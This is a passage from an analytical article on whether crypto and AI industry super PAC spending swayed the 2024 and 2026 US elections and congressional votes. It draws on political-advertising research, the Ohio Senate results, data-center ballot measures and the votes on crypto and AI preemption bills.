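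If the smaller total is right, 13 of the 18 House incumbents that Fairshake's parent committee backed that autumn (72%) won, and the network's candidates won all 35 to 40 of its other November races. Several of those other races were competitive, including the Senate races in Ohio, Michigan and Arizona, but most were not.

White also checked the odds for 39 candidates whom Coinbase's advocacy group Stand With Crypto endorsed in 2024. Before the election, 32 of them (82%) had at least a 75% chance of winning, and 27 had at least a 90% chance. Stand With Crypto's list is separate from Fairshake's, but the two groups share a major funder and want the same legislation. A group with a list like that could expect well over 80% of its candidates to win even if it spent nothing.

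### Why losses can mislead too

Networks also spend heavily on allies who are in trouble, which makes their money look less effective than it is. Suppose a network backs 20 candidates who each have a 30% chance of winning, and its advertising raises that to 40%. On average, eight of them will win instead of six, so the network gains two seats but still loses 12 of its 20 races. A network that backed 20 candidates who were certain to win would have a perfect record without changing any result.

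Some of the industries' worst results in 2026 came from this kind of spending. Most of the AI money for Darline Graham in South Carolina arrived after the race had become close. Fairshake backed Bryan Steil and Bill Huizenga, two useful House allies, in a very bad year for Republicans. They lost despite the money, but they might have lost by more without it.

Opponents also respond to spending. Governor Pritzker helped pay for Juliana Stratton's defence in Illinois, and the attack on Alex Bores brought in money for him. A simple comparison of spending and results therefore can't separate the effect of the advertising from the reasons for buying it or the other side's response.

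### Experiments with voters

The cleanest way to measure whether a campaign's message changes votes is to decide at random who sees it. Real campaigns seldom allow this on television. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* points out that no candidate will stop advertising to test whether it works. Researchers have therefore mostly had to experiment with smaller groups of voters, or with mail, phone calls and visits.

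*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies, conducted with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. Voters first filled in a long survey on many subjects, so that they would not connect it with the later visit. In the randomised studies, canvassers then gave some voters a political message and others an unrelated one, and a second survey measured the difference in whom the two groups supported.

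Kalla and Broockman estimated that campaign contact in the last two months of a general election persuades about one voter in 800, an average effect of essentially zero. On the most optimistic reading of the evidence, it persuades one in 175. Messages delivered months earlier did persuade people when researchers asked them soon afterwards, but the effect faded before election day. The rare exceptions involved a candidate with unusually unpopular positions and a campaign that worked hard to find the voters who might object to them.

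These results apply less directly to super PACs, which spend most of their money on advertising. Kalla and Broockman's best guess for the effect of television and online ads was also zero, but they had much less evidence on those.

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, reports 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Each week, people watched one or two real campaign advertisements or, for comparison, a car insurance commercial, and then answered questions about the candidates. The campaign advertisements moved opinions of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. The effect on voting intentions was too small to distinguish from zero.

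In the experiments, attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and outside groups' ads worked about as well as candidates' ads. This is some evidence that an ad is not less effective merely because a super PAC paid for it. But the experiments measured reactions right after viewing, among people who had agreed to watch, and nearly everyone already had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. The margin of error also allows for an effect of up to about two points, which would matter in a close race.

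Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) avoided the artificial setting by running online advertisements in randomly chosen precincts and comparing actual votes across precincts. The advertisements appeared more than 1.1 million times, and their effect on the Democratic vote share was again small.

### Studies of television markets

American television markets often divide neighbouring counties that are otherwise much alike. Viewers in one county may see hundreds more advertisements for a candidate than viewers in the next, because the two counties get their stations from different cities. Researchers can compare how the two counties voted.

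Spenkuch and Toniatti, in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, used this method to study the presidential elections from 2004 to 2012. When one side's advertising lead grew by one standard deviation (roughly a typical difference between places), its lead in the vote grew by about half a percentage point, while total turnout barely changed.

Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, extended the comparison to more than 4,500 general election races between 2000 and 2018. They counted how many more times one party's advertisements ran than the other's in the last two months, including advertisements from outside groups. They estimated the effect twice, once using every county in their data and once using only the counties along television market boundaries. The table gives the range between the two estimates.

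| Office | Gain in vote share from running 100 more advertisements than the opponent (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| President | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Senate | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Governor | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| House | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| State attorney general | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| State treasurer | 0.34 to 0.35 |

Each advertisement has a tiny effect, but a Senate campaign can run thousands of them. Sides and colleagues estimate that gaining one vote costs about $200 in a Senate race and $365 in a presidential one. A $2 million advantage in a Senate race would therefore bring in about 10,000 votes.

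The researchers found little sign of diminishing returns except at very high levels of advertising. But they calculated that a party going from an unusually big advertising deficit to an equally big lead would gain only about one point of the vote in a Senate race. That range covers nearly all the differences between neighbouring counties. They concluded that advertising could decide close races if one side had a substantial advantage, but did not claim that this happens often.

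These results do not necessarily conflict with the experiments. An advertisement that persuades one viewer in several thousand would appear to have no effect in an experiment with 1,000 people, but its effect could still add up over a whole campaign. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) describe advertising as having small effects per person that can accumulate, and they found that it is hard to predict which advertisements will persuade people. Campaigns can find out by testing them, but testing mainly benefits those with enough money to run the best ones widely.

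Researchers still disagree about whether advertising mainly turns out supporters or changes minds. Spenkuch has described it as "getting your own supporters off the couch" (quoted in Kellogg Insight's *To Rally Your Base, Buy Air Time*). Sides and colleagues found that advertising had no effect on which party's supporters turned out in the boundary counties, and concluded that it mostly changes minds. Persuasion better explains the differences between offices. If a Senate advertisement brought more Democrats to the polls, it should also help Democrats in other races on the same ballot, but in the boundary counties it did not.

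### Why primaries are different

In a general election, most voters can decide by party, and a few advertisements are unlikely to make a committed Republican vote for a Democrat. In a primary, the candidates usually all belong to the same party, so voters must choose on some other basis. Kalla and Broockman found clear effects from campaigning in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where party labels also give little help. Nearly all of those contests were competitive, so persuasion can work even when both sides campaign heavily.

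Voters also know less about candidates for lower offices. In the surveys that Sides and colleagues used, 15% of people could not say how liberal or conservative the presidential candidates were, compared with 37% for Senate candidates and 47% for House candidates. Advertising reduced that share most in House races. These were all general election candidates. A first-time candidate in a House primary is usually even less familiar, so an advertisement may be all a voter has heard about them.

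Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found no clear difference in effect between advertisements shown during the primaries and those shown in the autumn. But they tested presidential advertisements and asked people how they would vote in the general election, so they did not measure whether advertising changes votes in a primary. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw left out primary advertising. The evidence on primaries therefore comes from fairly few experiments, and little of it is about super PACs.

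Primaries also draw fewer voters, so the same sum buys a larger share of the advertising and the margin is often smaller. Yassamin Ansari and Valerie Foushee, for example, both won their primaries narrowly.

A super PAC has the best chance of deciding a primary when nobody answers its advertising. In Manhattan, counting Michael Bloomberg's money for Micah Lasher, outside groups spent nearly as much to defeat Alex Bores as to elect him. Leading the Future's $8 million may still have mattered, because Bores would have had a large advantage in outside spending without it, and he lost by only about four points.

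Even in primaries, super PAC spending often fails. Carrick Flynn was the kind of unknown candidate whom advertising should help most, yet he lost badly in Oregon in 2022 after Sam Bankman-Fried's super PAC spent more than $10 million supporting him. Stratton, by contrast, was a sitting lieutenant governor, so the attacks on her had to compete with what many Democrats already knew about her.

### Applying the research to Ohio in 2026

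Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted in Ohio by 2,354,302 votes to 2,104,029, a margin of 250,273 votes or 5.3 percentage points. The state certified the results on December 4, 2026, with 4.7 million ballots cast, according to The VW Independent's *Election results officially certified by Secretary of State* (2026). The final margin was much wider than when the networks called the race. Stevenson's *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances* (2026) reported a 1.9-point lead at that time.

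Crypto groups spent $64 million to help Husted. At $200 a vote, that should have moved 320,000 voters from Brown to him. Each switch takes a vote from Brown and adds one to Husted, so the margin would have shifted by 640,000 votes. At that rate, Brown would have won by 19 points without the crypto spending.

The table compares this with more cautious estimates. The ones from Kalla and Broockman assume that the campaign reached every voter.

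| Estimate | Voters moved to Husted | Change in the margin (points) | Brown's margin without crypto money (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 a vote (Sides and colleagues) | 320,000 | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| One point of vote share, from a very large advertising swing (Sides and colleagues) | 45,000 | 1.9 | 7.2 |
| One voter in 175 (Kalla and Broockman, most optimistic) | 27,000 | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| One voter in 800 (Kalla and Broockman, best guess) | 6,000 | 0.2 | 5.6 |

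A 19-point win for Brown is not believable. Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor on the same ballot, won by nearly eight points (Kasler, 2026, *2026 election in Ohio delivered close races, surprise endings and historic results*). Brown is popular in Ohio, but he is unlikely to have been 11 points more popular than Acton.

The calculation goes wrong because it applies an average price per vote to far more spending than that average was based on. By the lower of the two Senate estimates, moving 320,000 voters would take a lead of about 19,000 advertisements in every television market in Ohio. The largest lead for any Senate candidate in the data set was 14,500. The $200 figure also uses 2016 prices. Airtime has become more expensive since then, and stations can charge super PACs more than they charge candidates. At $400 a vote, the calculation would still imply that Brown would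 have won by about 12 points without the crypto money.

The other estimates are more plausible, and all of them imply that the money reduced Brown's margin by less than two points. Husted needed another 125,000 of Brown's voters to win, nearly three times as many as the whole $64 million moved if the one-point estimate is right.

### Brown's defeat in 2024 and victory in 2026

Brown faced heavy crypto spending twice in two years, but too much else changed between the two elections to isolate its effect. The spending rose by about 60%, from $40 million to $64 million, and his result improved by nine points, which doesn't mean the money helped him. His race before those two, five years before Fairshake existed, is a reminder of how much the political climate matters.

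| Year | Type of election | Crypto spending to defeat Brown | Brown's margin (points) | Other results in Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Midterm, Trump in office | None from Fairshake | Won by 6.8 | Republicans won every other statewide political office |
| 2024 | Presidential, Trump on the ballot | $40 million | Lost by 3.6 | Trump won by 11 |
| 2026 | Midterm, Trump in office | $64 million | Won by 5.3 | Acton won by nearly 8 |

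Brown won in both midterms when Trump was an unpopular president and lost when Trump was on the ballot. Before the 2026 vote, David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson that "the biggest factor right now is that Trump's popularity has plummeted". Democrats then won almost every statewide office in Ohio, so Brown's win doesn't need a special explanation.

In 2024 Brown was a sitting senator defending a long record. In 2026 he faced a different opponent, Husted, who was the incumbent only because the governor had appointed him. Jessica Taylor of the Cook Political Report, which rates elections, thought Brown functioned "more as the incumbent" and Husted was a comparative newcomer, according to Ballotpedia's *Appointed senator and former senator face off* (2026). The research on little-known candidates suggests that advertising for Husted should therefore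 have been more useful than advertising against Brown, whom Ohioans had known for decades.

Comparing Brown with other Democrats in the same year removes some of the effect of the national mood, and it makes his 2026 victory look less impressive. In 2024 he did about seven and a half points better against Moreno than Harris did against Trump, but he lost. In 2026 he won, but did about two and a half points worse than Acton. Crypto money may have hurt him more in 2026 than in 2024. But Acton was running against Vivek Ramaswamy, who had never held elected office, while Brown faced Husted, who had won statewide before. That difference in opponents could easily explain a gap of that size.

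The research can also be used to test the industry's claim that it defeated Brown in 2024. He lost by 206,434 votes, so about 103,000 voters would have had to switch for him to win. Crypto groups spent $40 million, so they decided the race if they moved voters for less than about $390 each. At the published average of $200 per voter, they would have moved about 200,000 voters, enough to decide the race. By the one-point estimate, they would have moved only about 55,000, and Moreno would have won without their spending.

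The 2026 result makes the industry's claim less likely, though it doesn't disprove it. If $390 had been enough to move a voter in both years, Brown would have won in 2026 by about 12 points without the crypto spending, more than four points ahead of Acton. That is possible, since he ran so far ahead of his party in 2024. The money may also have worked better in 2024, when there was less of it. However, WYSU's *Republican political newcomer Bernie Moreno ousts Ohio Democratic Sen. Sherrod Brown* (2024) put total outside spending on that race in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

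Brown's two elections rule out the strongest version of the industry's claim, that opposing crypto is enough to end a senator's career. They fit the smaller effects found in the research much better. If crypto money set Brown back by one or two points in each election, it didn't change who won either time.

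## Why might AI money meet more resistance than crypto money did?

AI money faced richer opponents in 2026 than crypto money had in 2024, and the AI industry had itself become a campaign issue. AI companies also disagreed about regulation, while most crypto companies wanted the same bill. These differences hurt Leading the Future's fundraising and probably made the group more cautious. It is much less clear that they cost its candidates many votes, because crypto spending also had poor results in 2026 without most of these problems.

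### What voters thought of crypto and AI

Crypto was barely a campaign issue in 2024. Fairshake's advertisements avoided it, and the Democrats who beat two House incumbents it backed in California had not run against the industry. When Katie Porter complained about the money spent against her, she blamed billionaires. Candidates would have talked about crypto if they had expected it to win votes, so their silence suggests that few voters cared much about it. Voters may still have vaguely distrusted the industry, especially after FTX collapsed, but an advertisement about the cost of insulin gave them no reason to think of it.

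AI is harder to keep out of a campaign than crypto because it needs data centers, the buildings that house its computers. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found in March 2026 that 71% of Americans opposed building one in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 7% were strongly in favour. Opposition was lower for nuclear power plants, another kind of big project that people often object to having near their homes. Gallup asks about them in the same way, and 53% opposed a local one. That figure has never passed 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

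How quickly this opposition grew is less clear. HotHardware, citing the Washington Post, reports a rise from about 47% in late 2025 to roughly 70% in March. Gallup had never asked the question before March, so the lower figure must come from another poll, and different wording may explain some of the gap.

Majorities in every party opposed a local data center, though more Democrats (56%) than Republicans (39%) were strongly opposed. Opposition was highest in the Midwest and the South, at about three quarters. A Republican candidate in the South therefore could not assume that only Democrats would object to money tied to data centers.

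However, people can oppose a data center without wanting stricter AI laws. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned data centers' use of resources, especially water and energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Worries about AI itself made up most of the rest. Someone who objects to a data center because of its water use may have no opinion on preemption, the policy Leading the Future cares about most.

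Jobs are an argument for both sides. In Gallup's survey, 55% of those who wanted a local data center mentioned the jobs it would bring. But canvassers for Make the Road Action, a progressive group, often heard from voters who feared that AI would replace workers, according to *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article in In These Times by two of the group's organisers.

The same article cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 56% of voters called data centers a key issue in their vote for Congress. That is a large share for such a new issue, but voters can call many issues important, and the poll doesn't show how many put data centers first. Concern about data centers also overlaps with concern about the cost of living. More than 77% of the voters Make the Road Action surveyed in northeastern Pennsylvania were worried about the growth of data centers, particularly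 its effect on their electricity bills. Some of the backlash against AI was therefore part of the wider anger about prices that hurt Republicans in 2026.

### The ballot measures

Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, as Stan reported. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

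These results are stronger evidence than a poll because people had to go out and vote. But such measures are most likely to reach the ballot where a developer has proposed a project or residents have already organised, so they are weaker evidence about places where no data center is expected. People could also vote against a data center without changing their vote for Congress. For example, a Republican worried about water could reject the project and still vote for a Republican senator whom the AI industry supported.

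Months earlier, politicians had noticed the risk of being associated with data centers. By June, Michigan Democrats were arguing over Governor Gretchen Whitmer's appearance with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman at the site of a large data center, according to Fortune (2026).

### Candidates who campaigned against the money

In South Carolina, Annie Andrews nicknamed Darline Graham "Data Center Darline". The nickname worked as an attack because voters already had an opinion about data centers. A similar nickname about crypto would have needed an explanation in 2024.

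In New York, Alex Bores had made Leading the Future's spending a campaign issue by the time the group spent its first $1 million against him. He told Transformer that the attack ads ran so often that he saw them on TV in his neighbourhood deli. In Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*, he argued that his "willingness to stand up to the political influence" behind the ads could encourage Democratic leaders to act on AI. According to Bot Mutiny, he told The Intercept after losing that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

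He had reason to find some good in a defeat, but the race did attract national coverage of AI money. Most of Leading the Future's advertisements didn't mention AI, but reporters still wrote about who had paid for them.

Transformer found that Democrats in Illinois, at least, seemed happy to take AI money. Candidates also campaigned against more than just AI money. In 2026, Sherrod Brown raised money by telling supporters that the crypto industry was trying to buy his seat. Candidates may simply have learned by then how to campaign against an industry super PAC, in which case Fairshake would have faced the same resistance.

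### Public First and its allies

The largest group opposing Leading the Future's candidates was Public First, a network launched a few months after Leading the Future to counter its influence. Both networks have a super PAC for each party. Public First wants stronger safeguards for AI and would keep state laws until a thorough federal law replaces them.

Part of the Public First network's money comes from inside the AI industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave $1 million, according to Sledge. Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that it not use the money on elections. But if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's policy work, the network may be able to spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. In New York, Bores's rivals still treated Public First as Anthropic's political arm despite the condition.

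Leading the Future probably spent $25 million to $30 million of the two networks' $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, which leaves at least $20 million for Public First. The two sides were therefore fairly evenly matched in the primaries, where research suggests advertising has the best chance of changing the result.

An opponent of that size matters because the effect of advertising depends largely on how much more one side runs than the other. Public First could therefore limit Leading the Future's influence even in races where the candidate it backed lost. Without Public First and its allies, Bores would have faced $8 million of attacks with little outside help.

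Crypto had no comparable opponent in 2024. In Ohio, the Senate Democrats' super PAC spent far more against Bernie Moreno than the crypto groups spent for him, but it was trying to hold a Democratic seat, not to regulate crypto. It had no reason to oppose Fairshake in a House primary in Alabama or Arizona. In Illinois in 2026, Juliana Stratton survived Fairshake's attacks with help from a wealthy governor rather than a national group opposed to crypto.

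Smaller groups joined Public First in 2026. According to Hashim and Irwin, the Guardrails Alliance, which some OpenAI employees fund, reported $1.65 million in new donations in mid-October and had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. A new group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California Democrat who has long worked for AI safety laws.

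Hashim and Irwin argue that the founders of Leading the Future underestimated how much money would come from AI company employees. These employees can afford to keep giving for a long time. Many at OpenAI and Anthropic own shares, and each company was worth close to $1 trillion by September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center.

### The other AI groups

Quartz called the contest the AI industry's "first true Washington spending war" and traced part of it to the rivalry between Altman and Amodei. The two clenched their fists instead of holding hands at a photo opportunity meant to show unity. Their companies compete for customers, and their leaders have disagreed for years about how dangerous AI is. Crypto companies compete too, but in 2024 their largest political donors all wanted to limit the Securities and Exchange Commission's power over the industry.

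AI groups had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million on federal races by mid-August 2026 (Jenkins, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, 2026). The table shows why those totals do not measure the strength of a single lobby.

| Group | What it supports | Money in the 2026 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One national framework for AI | $37.6 million on candidates |
| Building the Future, part of Leading the Future's network | Data centers | $2.5 million, included in the figure above |
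| Meta's super PACs | Meta's interests in state politics | $65 million committed |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Republicans, and AI itself in at least one advertisement | About $2 million in three Senate races |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | At least $20 million in the primaries |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opponents of Leading the Future's candidates | $1.2 million by mid-October |
| Tomorrow Together | AI safety | $4 million announced |

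Meta and Leading the Future both want to avoid a separate set of AI rules in each state, but Meta set up its own committees. It may prefer to choose for itself which legislators to support, whereas a shared network would also have to consider what Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans want. Leading the Future therefore lacked a donor that could easily have replaced the $25 million the Brockmans withheld. Fairshake, by contrast, had persuaded the biggest companies in its industry to give to the same committee.

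The industry's supporters also disagreed about whether to help Democrats. An unnamed person familiar with President Trump's thinking told NBC News in October 2025 that it was "inexplicable" for any company to fund a group co-led by Josh Vlasto, who had worked for the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. The person called it "a slap in the face", according to *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. A separate AI group, Innovation Council Action, is aligned with Trump.

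Crypto had a similar partisan split by 2026, when the Winklevoss twins and others funded groups that supported only or mainly Republicans. But those groups still wanted friendlier rules for crypto, while Public First and the Guardrails Alliance were trying to defeat candidates backed by another part of the AI industry.

### Altman's verdict on AI money

Altman told Politico in an interview published on October 5, 2026, that the industry's spending on the midterms was clearly not working. The remark drew attention because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors behind that spending. According to *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), InoSMI's Russian translation of the interview, Altman said he understood why people view AI so negatively and doubted that political spending would change their minds. He wanted the industry to solve the problems that worry people, and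 complained that many of its members did not understand the situation at all.

Altman was mainly talking about public opinion, which Leading the Future's super PACs had hardly tried to change. A network could fail to make AI more popular and still elect its allies to Congress. His criticism applies better to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, which paid for advertising and influencers to promote the industry's views.

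Altman also had reasons to distance himself from Leading the Future. OpenAI's employees had spent months objecting to Brockman's donations, and the company had begun to support some of the safety rules that Anthropic wanted. In September Amodei had called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Altman backed him the same day, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. Altman still told Politico that the two companies disagreed on regulation, because he would accept some misuse of AI in exchange for wide access to it. But he no longer sided with the investors funding Leading the Future, which left the network without a strong defender at the best-known AI company.

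### How much the national swing explains

The best reason to doubt that hostility to AI explains Leading the Future's losses is that crypto-backed candidates also lost in 2026. Crypto had no equivalent of the fight over data centers, yet most of its general election money went to races it lost. Both industries had mainly supported Republicans in a very good year for Democrats. A comparison of crypto in 2024 with AI in 2026 therefore reflects differences between the two years as well as between the industries.

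The national swing between the parties mattered much less in the primaries, and the results there don't show that AI money did worse than crypto money. Leading the Future spent a larger share of its primary money on the winning side than the crypto super PACs did, unless Bores's defeat counts as a failure.

The South Carolina result could support either explanation. The state rarely elects Democrats to the Senate, so Graham's defeat seems to have had an unusual cause. But Democrats also won in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, where AI groups spent far less, and Graham was a political newcomer.

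In These Times argues that AI decided several other races. Will Lawrence, a Democrat who campaigned on holding AI companies accountable, unseated Republican Tom Barrett in Michigan's 7th District. Barrett had taken contributions from technology executives and voted to stop states from regulating AI. Two Pennsylvania Republicans with similar donors, Ryan Mackenzie and Rob Bresnahan, also lost. But Republican incumbents were losing across the country that year, which could also explain all three results.

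The article adds that about half of the incumbents who took money from Palantir lost. Showing that the money hurt them would require comparing them with incumbents of the same party, in similar districts, who took none. The authors had campaigned against Big Tech, and they describe Leading the Future as run by Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, who were donors to it. Their experience of talking to voters is useful, but their account of why candidates lost needs more evidence.

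Their most interesting example is Jimmy Gomez, an incumbent California Democrat friendly to the technology industry, who lost to a more progressive challenger in what the news outlet Punchbowl called an "AI proxy battle". A swing from Republicans to Democrats can't explain that loss. But this is a single race that other disagreements could have decided, and incumbents sometimes lose to challengers from their own side for reasons unrelated to AI.

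The behavior of donors and of Leading the Future itself is better evidence of special resistance to AI money. Crypto companies kept funding Fairshake, which spent heavily in Ohio despite its failures in the Illinois primaries. Brockman withheld half of his promised gift after OpenAI staff objected. Leading the Future then left more than $20 million unspent and spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

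## Does the money influence lawmakers even when its candidates lose?

The money may influence some votes, but probably fewer than the networks' reputation suggests. Many Democrats helped pass a crypto law in 2025, after Fairshake's apparent victories the year before. But in September 2026, no Democratic senator voted for the bill the industry wanted most. Congress has refused several times to override state AI laws, before and after Leading the Future started spending.

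### The deterrence argument

A network can affect how lawmakers vote without running an advertisement against them. It builds a large fund, spends part of it against one or two well-known critics, and lets everyone see how much is left. Sledge describes Fairshake's model similarly, as a war chest for punishing opponents and rewarding allies in both parties. Other incumbents have to consider whether voting against the industry is worth the risk of becoming the next target. If enough of them decide it isn't, the network gets the policy it wants, and election results don't show its influence.

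To be influenced, lawmakers only have to believe that the money caused a candidate's defeat. When Katie Porter and Sherrod Brown lost in 2024, their colleagues could not tell how much Fairshake's spending had contributed. Lawmakers also have to believe the fund is large, which gives networks a reason to advertise its size. In January 2026, Leading the Future claimed to have $70 million in cash, and its leaders said, according to NOTUS, that candidates who "grasp the stakes" could expect the network's help. An announced total larger than the one in the filings can influence lawmakers almost as much as money the network actually has.

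Even a small risk of attack could change a lawmaker's vote on an issue that few constituents care about. Suppose a member of Congress thinks that a vote carries a 5% chance of provoking an attack, and that an attack would cut the chance of re-election by ten percentage points. On average, that vote lowers the chance of re-election by half a percentage point. That might be enough to change a vote on which agency oversees digital tokens. It would rarely change a vote on something constituents care about, where giving in to the industry could hurt the member's chances more than defying it. A party can also protect its members by voting together, since no network can afford to attack all of them.

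If deterrence works, some lawmakers should have moved toward the industry after the 2024 defeats, and those with difficult elections ahead should have moved the most. Evidence against it would include each party voting much as it had before, or members defying a network that had plenty of money to use against them. Lawmakers' explanations of their votes are less useful, since anyone who voted out of fear would have good reason to give another explanation.

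### Research on money and votes

Most studies of ordinary campaign contributions have found little effect on how members of Congress vote. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 of them. In roughly three quarters of cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to have the opposite effect from the one expected. Lawmakers' party, their own beliefs and their voters' preferences explained their votes much better.

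The evidence that money buys access is stronger. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. It told some offices, chosen at random, that these members were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Lawmakers and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when told the members were donors.

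These studies cover money that donors gave, but deterrence depends largely on money that a group could spend and doesn't. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models an interest group that can threaten to fund a candidate's opponent. In the model, a candidate who gives in may receive very little, so the group's visible spending understates its influence. The theory is plausible but hard to test, because a group with great influence and a group with none could both spend very little.

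*Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021) compares the roughly half of states where Citizens United ended bans on corporate election spending with the states that had no such bans. The states that lost their bans went on to adopt more corporate-friendly policies on issues that matter to business in general, but not on other issues. The comparison captures the effect of threats to spend as well as actual spending, though it can't separate the two. It also covers only state legislatures, which voters follow less closely than Congress.

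### How Democrats voted on crypto

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on July 18, 2025, regulates stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a constant value, usually one dollar. CNBC attributed the law and progress on the CLARITY Act to Fairshake's spending in 2024. The table shows how each party voted on these two bills and on an earlier bill, FIT21, which covered the same subject as the CLARITY Act and passed the House before Brown's defeat. It counts independents who caucus with the Democrats as Democrats.

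| Vote | Democrats for | Democrats against | Republicans for | Republicans against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT21, House, May 2024 | 71 | 133 | 208 | 3 |
| GENIUS Act, Senate, June 2025 | 18 | 28 | 50 | 2 |
| GENIUS Act, House, July 2025 | 102 | 110 | 206 | 12 |
| CLARITY Act, House, July 2025 | 78 | 134 | 216 | 0 |
| CLARITY Act, Senate motion, September 2026 | 0 | 46 | 49 | 4 |

Brown's defeat in Ohio, which did the most for Fairshake's reputation, seems to have changed few votes in the House. Among House Democrats who voted, 35% supported FIT21 before his defeat and 37% supported the CLARITY Act after it. The comparison is imperfect because the bills and some of the members differed. Porter had also lost before the FIT21 vote, so some Democrats may already have been worried about Fairshake.

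The House voted on the GENIUS and CLARITY Acts on the same day, and at least 24 Democrats supported the first but not the second. Fairshake wanted both bills to pass and posed the same threat to members who opposed either one, so those Democrats must have had other reasons for treating the bills differently.

The Senate vote on the GENIUS Act fits the deterrence argument better. Eighteen Democrats voted for it, including Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, whom Fairshake's network had supported in 2024. But Democrats had united to block an earlier version in May 2025, and 16 of them voted to advance the bill only after negotiators changed it. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who supported the bill, called it imperfect but better than no rules. Fear of Fairshake may have made some Democrats more willing to negotiate, though they were evidently still willing to vote no.

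### The Senate blocks the CLARITY Act

Critics considered the CLARITY Act too lenient and objected that it would give most of the oversight to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the smaller of the two regulators, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Moore reported that the Senate Banking Committee approved the bill 15 to 9 in May 2026. Republicans held 13 of the committee's 24 seats, so at least two Democrats must have voted for it.

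No Democrat voted to advance the Clarity Act on the Senate floor. The motion on September 15 needed 60 votes and failed 49 to 50, with four Republicans joining the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Slotkin and Gallego did not vote for it, despite the help they had received from crypto super PACs. Neither did Jon Ossoff, who had supported the GENIUS Act and was seven weeks from an election in Georgia, which Trump had carried.

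The Democrats' no votes are the strongest evidence that crypto's money did not deter lawmakers, because Fairshake still had a great deal of it. The group spent more than half of its total for the cycle after July. But even the $170 million it held in March would have paid for only three campaigns the size of the one in Ohio, so it could not have threatened every Democrat who voted no.

Fairshake also failed to punish the senators who had defied it. Almost all of its spending against Democrats in 2026 targeted people outside Congress, such as Brown and Juliana Stratton. The network had little time to change its plans, and most senators were not up for election that year. But a Democrat deciding how to vote on the next crypto bill will know that voting against this one had few consequences.

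### How much Trump explains

The Trump administration can account for much of what the crypto industry gained after 2024. Trump's chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, Paul Atkins, is a former adviser to the industry, according to NPR. The agency dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025 and ended its case against Ripple that August. Neither decision required a vote in Congress, and Fairshake had spent only on congressional races.

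House Republicans already supported crypto legislation almost unanimously in 2024, so neither Trump nor Fairshake had many of them left to persuade. The larger change came in the Senate, where Republicans took control and could bring crypto bills to a vote. Democrats ended up with 47 seats, so they would have lost the majority, and Brown the chairmanship of the Banking Committee, even if he had won in Ohio.

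Trump's support also made it harder for Democrats to vote for the CLARITY Act. Moore reports that they objected to the Trump family's crypto businesses, and that banks had fought the industry over whether stablecoins could pay a yield. Fairshake's money may have pushed some Democrats toward the bill while dislike of Trump pushed them away. The September vote shows that other considerations mattered more, but it doesn't rule out that the threat had some effect.

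### Preemption of state AI laws

The AI industry's main request failed in Congress before Leading the Future existed. In the summer of 2025, Republicans tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because some supporters, including Ted Cruz of Texas, voted for removal once it was clear they would lose.

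If the new network had frightened Congress, later attempts should have done better. The table lists the main ones.

| Date | Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | House Republicans seek to put preemption in the annual defense bill | Congress leaves it out |
| December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | Creates a federal task force to sue states and withholds some broadband money from them |
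| March 2026 | White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules | Not a law, and opponents dispute the agency's authority |
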